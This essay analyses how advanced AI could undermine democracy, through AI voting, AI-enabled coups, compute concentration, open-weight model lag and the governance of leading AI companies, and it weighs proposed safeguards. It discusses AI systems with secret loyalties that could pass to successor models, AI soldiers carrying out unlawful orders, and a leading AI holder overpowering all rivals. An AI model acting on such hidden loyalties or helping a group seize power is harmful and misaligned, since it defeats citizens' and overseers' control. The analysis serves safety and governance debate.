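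Suppose AIs can vote, and one party is 100,000 votes behind in an election where 5 million people vote. If it costs $10 to run and register a copy of an AI, the party could win by spending about $1 million. Its rival could do the same, and the election would soon go to whichever side could buy the most votes. A ruler would then need the support of whoever owns the most computing power, rather than half the country, and would have little reason to provide clean water for everyone. Nobody could rely on next year's voters to keep this year's promises.

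Goldstein and Salib suggest several safeguards, including denying the vote to AIs that simply do what a particular person wants, because they would give that person extra votes. This is sensible, but someone with a million assistants would have a strong incentive to claim that the assistants made their own decisions. Elections for the City of London's local council already raise a version of this problem, since they give businesses votes according to the size of their workforce. A firm there might eventually ask whether its AI agents count as staff.

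Another safeguard is to limit all AIs together to a fixed share of the vote. Each new copy would then dilute the votes of other AIs without affecting people's. But even a small share can decide an election if AIs vote together. If their share is c, people who oppose them need more than

0.5 ÷ (1 − c)

of the human vote to win. With a limit of 10%, that is about 55.6%. No American presidential candidate has won that much of the popular vote since Ronald Reagan in 1984. With a limit of 1%, opponents would need about 50.5%, which is much more manageable but would give AIs little say.

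Governments could also restrict copying, or require each copy to have randomly varied political views. If the views were random, a party that made a thousand more voters would create about as many opponents as supporters. But someone would have to check that the maker hadn't biased the views, which is hard when nobody can read an AI's opinions reliably. Another option is to build basic liberal values into every new AI. That might protect elections from the AIs, but it would give a lot of power to whoever defined those values.

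Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them, and they compare this with the American Bill of Rights. They think everyone should prefer such rules, because a race to create voters would be expensive and might destroy the democracy that all sides benefit from. That is true of parties who don't know who would win the race. A company that already owned most of the world's computing power might be less willing to accept the rules, so it would be wise to adopt them before such a company exists.

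The simplest rule would be to give AIs no vote, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes keeping them out of politics. That rule could be hard to keep if, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue, a group gets the vote because it could otherwise revolt. If AIs one day had that power and people didn't, people would be in the position of the rich, with votes to share and good reason to fear those who had none. The rich in the example gave up 25 of their 80 to avoid a revolution. They could count the poor before deciding, but people who offered votes to AIs would also need some way to keep the number of AIs from growing.

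## Whether one group or system could overpower all the others

An election settles who governs only if the loser can't ignore the result. In March 1920, the nationalist official Wolfgang Kapp tried to overthrow the German republic with a brigade of soldiers. The army's leaders wouldn't fire on fellow troops, so the elected government fled Berlin. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature, and workers across the country went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

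The army refused to fight for the republic, which nearly fell, but officials and workers saved it by refusing to serve Kapp. If AI had been doing all their jobs, the outcome would have depended on whom the AI obeyed.

### How AI could make a coup easier

In their 2025 report "AI-Enabled Coups", Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, because it could replace the many people whose help a coup has always needed.

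Suppose everyone a plotter brings in has a chance r of refusing and raising the alarm. If the plot needs n people, the chance that none of them does so is

(1 − r)^n

With r at 1%, a plot that needs ten people has a 90% chance of staying secret, and one that needs 1,000 has about one chance in 23,000. Real plotters pick people they trust and tell most of their soldiers nothing until the last moment, so the formula exaggerates how safe we are. But it shows how much a plotter would gain by replacing 990 of the 1,000 people with machines.

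Davidson and colleagues worry about three situations, and they suggest safeguards for each.

| Danger | Who could exploit it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI soldiers and officials that openly answer to one leader | A head of government or military commander | Official AI must refuse unlawful orders, and no one person may command it alone |
| AI with a secret loyalty to someone | People who train the AI, or who break into the company | Independent audits, tight security and several suppliers |
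| A few people with sole access to the best AI | The leaders of an AI project | Share the capabilities among several bodies, and monitor how insiders use them |

A secret loyalty is the hardest of these to guard against, because people can't resist a plot they don't know about. An army could test a system for years, find it reliable, and still miss the loyalty. If AI also does much of the work of building its successors, the loyalty could pass to the next generation without anyone else joining the plot.

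South Korea shows how hard the rule about unlawful orders can be to apply. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Members got past them and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the constitutional court removed Yoon from office, it credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. The court took four months to reach its ruling, but an AI soldier would have had to judge the decree within hours. Every copy would probably have reached the same verdict. They might all have refused and stopped Yoon faster than the hesitant soldiers did, or they might all have obeyed without hesitating.

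Buying from several suppliers also doesn't always reduce the risk of a coup. If each supplier's system has an independent 2% chance of having a secret loyalty, an army with a single supplier runs a 2% risk. If the army divides its forces equally among three suppliers, and any two can stop the third, a coup needs two disloyal systems, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. But a few battalions have often been enough to take a capital while the rest of the army waited to see who would win. If any third of the forces can succeed alone, using three suppliers raises the risk to nearly 6%.

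### Has any institution ever been dominant?

A related fear is that advanced AI could let an institution preserve a set of values indefinitely. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that this could happen if the institution had uncontested military and economic dominance. Goldstein and Salib are sceptical. They reply that no institution in history has had such dominance, and they see no obvious way for advanced AI to give it to one in a liberal democracy, where elections, divided powers and individual rights exist to prevent it.

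In one path described in the 2022 paper, most of the world's powers agree to set up such an institution. Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups with different values would want this, since contracts, elections and legislation already let them make weaker commitments that don't last forever. That is a good answer to dominance by consent, but a coup requires neither consent nor dominance over the world. The plotters only have to beat their opponents at home, often for just a few days. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded.

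Goldstein and Salib could answer that hardly any of those successes were in rich democracies. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that no democracy fell between 1950 and 1990 in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. This is the best historical evidence for their view, but nobody is sure why rich democracies survive. AI may not change much if they survive because their citizens have come to value elections. But they may survive because a complicated economy gives millions of people some way to obstruct a usurper, in which case AI that does those people's work would remove the protection.

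The same uncertainty affects the claim that no institution has ever been dominant. Every ruler so far has depended on people who could refuse to help, so the historical record provides little evidence about a ruler who doesn't need such people.

### Four years alone with the bomb

A reader of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* pointed out that democracies have already lived with an overwhelming weapon, and that "Oppenheimer also didn't take over." J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The United States tested one in July 1945 and was the only country that had them until the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. During those four years, American voters took control of Congress from the president's party, and Congress transferred the bomb programme from the army to a civilian commission.

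So a democratic government can hold a decisive weapon alone without becoming a dictatorship, which is evidence against the view that such an advantage corrupts a government almost automatically. The reader expects much the same of AI projects, because officials would see a decisive system coming and step in, and because the organisations likely to build one have shown little interest in seizing power. The reader's example is Anthropic, which launched a project to fix security flaws its AI could have exploited. That is encouraging about the company's present leaders, but the worry is also about later leaders and greater temptations.

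The comparison is weaker for seizures of power at home, because a bomb can't arrest a judge, collect taxes, read people's letters or run a ministry. A president who had lost an election couldn't have governed Illinois by threatening to destroy Chicago. Superhuman AI could do the policing and administration as well as the fighting. Even abroad, the American nuclear monopoly was of limited use, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite it.

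AI can also help to build its successor and so lengthen its owner's lead, which the atomic bomb couldn't do. Two physicists at Oppenheimer's laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, shortened the American monopoly on the bomb by separately passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Hall said decades later that he had feared an American monopoly. A project as large as the Manhattan Project, which employed more than a hundred thousand people at its peak, can't easily keep everyone loyal. An AI project staffed mainly by AI could keep its secrets, and therefore its lead, for longer.

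If the United States alone had superhuman AI, its own voters might still restrain it, but everyone else would have to hope that they did. As the same reader noted, more than 95% of the world's people aren't American.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Little evidence about military AI is public, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their account. The best available figures are therefore for civilian models and chips, and they measure how quickly the public gets something close to the best AI.

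*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind when they came out, and Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

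The true gap is probably longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a public test, even unintentionally, so the private tests may be more accurate.

Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in internet cryptography with models they hadn't released, so the gap between released and unreleased systems can matter. If a company's best private model is four months ahead of its best public one, someone using Kimi is about seven months behind the company's own staff. Outsiders can't check the size of this last gap, though it would matter most in a coup from inside a company.

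According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at that time, up from 63% in early 2024.

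The developers' share of the world's AI computing capacity may be growing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Both companies' capacity is probably growing faster than their spending, because a dollar tends to buy more computing power each year.

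### Could the next generation beat all the last?

Dickens's test for a safe path is that no new generation of AI can overpower all the copies of the previous one. We can apply it roughly to these figures. Let c be the leader's share of the world's computing power, t its lead in years, and g the number of times stronger the AI on a given chip becomes in a year. If strength adds up, and everyone else joins forces with AI that is t years older, the leader can beat them all when

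c × g^t > 1 − c

The table shows how large g has to be.

| Leader's share of computing power | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 1,000 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 30 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| More than 50% | Any growth is enough | Any growth is enough | Any growth is enough |

A company with 15% of the chips and a three-month lead could beat everyone else only if AI became a thousand times stronger in a year. With a six-month lead, AI would have to become 32 times stronger in a year. Suppose AI becomes six times stronger each year, which is too slow for the company to win. If research then speeds up so that each year brings two years' worth of progress, g rises from 6 to 6² = 36, and the company can win with the same chips and the same six-month lead.

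Nobody knows the real value of g, because no benchmark measures how well a model would do in a conflict. The formula also leaves out, among other things, the leader's closest rivals, which have private models of their own and may be only weeks behind. This makes the world safer than the lag of open-weight models suggests. Nor does the formula account for the fact that, for now, an army could defeat the strongest model by cutting off its electricity.

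The result also depends on whom we count as one party. The five companies that own 71% of the computing power are all American. They compete with each other, but that would offer little protection if the US government took control of all five. The government would then be in the bottom row of the table.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that democracies might work very differently depending on who owns AI. They imagine a single system owned by the government, a handful of fiercely competing companies, many cheap models close to the frontier, or billions of AIs that own themselves. In late 2026, the world is somewhere between the second and third scenarios. How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier is one of the best indicators of which way it is moving.

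### Who controls a leading company

Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing shows in unusual detail who would decide what a leading AI company does. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock. A single share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The co-founders keep that vote even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Public shareholders split the other 49.9% and, according to the filing, generally can't affect the outcome of any vote.

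A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trust has five seats, one empty at the time of the filing, and its own special share has no economic value. So neither the founders nor the trustees control everything. If most of the founders can't agree, their share is voted the same way as the public's shares. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

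This arrangement prevents a rich investor from buying control of the company and any single founder from deciding a vote alone. It also leaves only four founders and three trustees in charge, and no voter or ordinary shareholder could remove them. Whether that is dangerous depends on how strong the company's AI becomes and whether anyone outside can still overrule it. The structure has attracted attention, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) notes that the company will be asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

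Besides votes, Anthropic is constrained by its need for lenders, customers and landlords. It has $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Amazon and Google own non-voting stock in Anthropic, but as major owners of AI chips they probably have more leverage than a shareholder with a vote.

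Employees are another constraint. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its staff. The staff overruled the body that was supposed to supervise him, so this wasn't clearly a victory for accountability. But employees could make the same threat against a chief executive who tried something outrageous. If AI did most of their work, nobody would need to bargain with them.

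### Wide access and misuse

The most direct way to stop anyone from having a decisive lead is to give everyone good AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the case for open models. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Because nobody can recall a downloaded model, its users don't depend on a company's goodwill. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

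But the same access helps attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. A fix shows a careful reader where the flaw was, but until recently few people had the skill to exploit it that quickly.

The danger grows with the number of users. If one person in ten million wants to cause mass deaths, a billion users will include about a hundred such people. Even if society has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* proposes giving everyone a personal AI. One reader suggested adding a step in which developers look for destructive uses of each new model and delay its release until countermeasures exist.

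Preventing a takeover doesn't require a billion users, though. If twenty independent bodies had equally strong AI, any one of them would face nineteen others. Adding more holders beyond that does little to stop a lone plotter but keeps raising the risk of misuse. This is a good reason to prefer the approach of Davidson and colleagues, who would share the most dangerous capabilities among several institutions, such as rival companies, different branches of government and outside auditors. Everyone else could still have AI that helps them check a contract or follow what their government is doing.

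Twenty holders of advanced AI could also make a deal with each other. Eleven of them acting together would outnumber the rest, and a public without comparable AI could do little to stop them. So the public needs AI that isn't too far behind theirs, even if it doesn't get the most dangerous capabilities right away.

The lag of open-weight models already works as a crude compromise between these aims. It gives defenders a few months to prepare before everyone has a new capability, then gives the public something nearly as good as what the leaders had. The public gives up more by waiting when progress is faster. If AI becomes six times stronger each year, a three-month delay leaves the leaders with models about 1.6 times as strong as everyone else's. If the pace doubles, the same delay leaves them with models about 2.4 times as strong. Pacing rules for the leading companies would therefore reduce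 how much the public gives up during a delay long enough for people to install their security updates.
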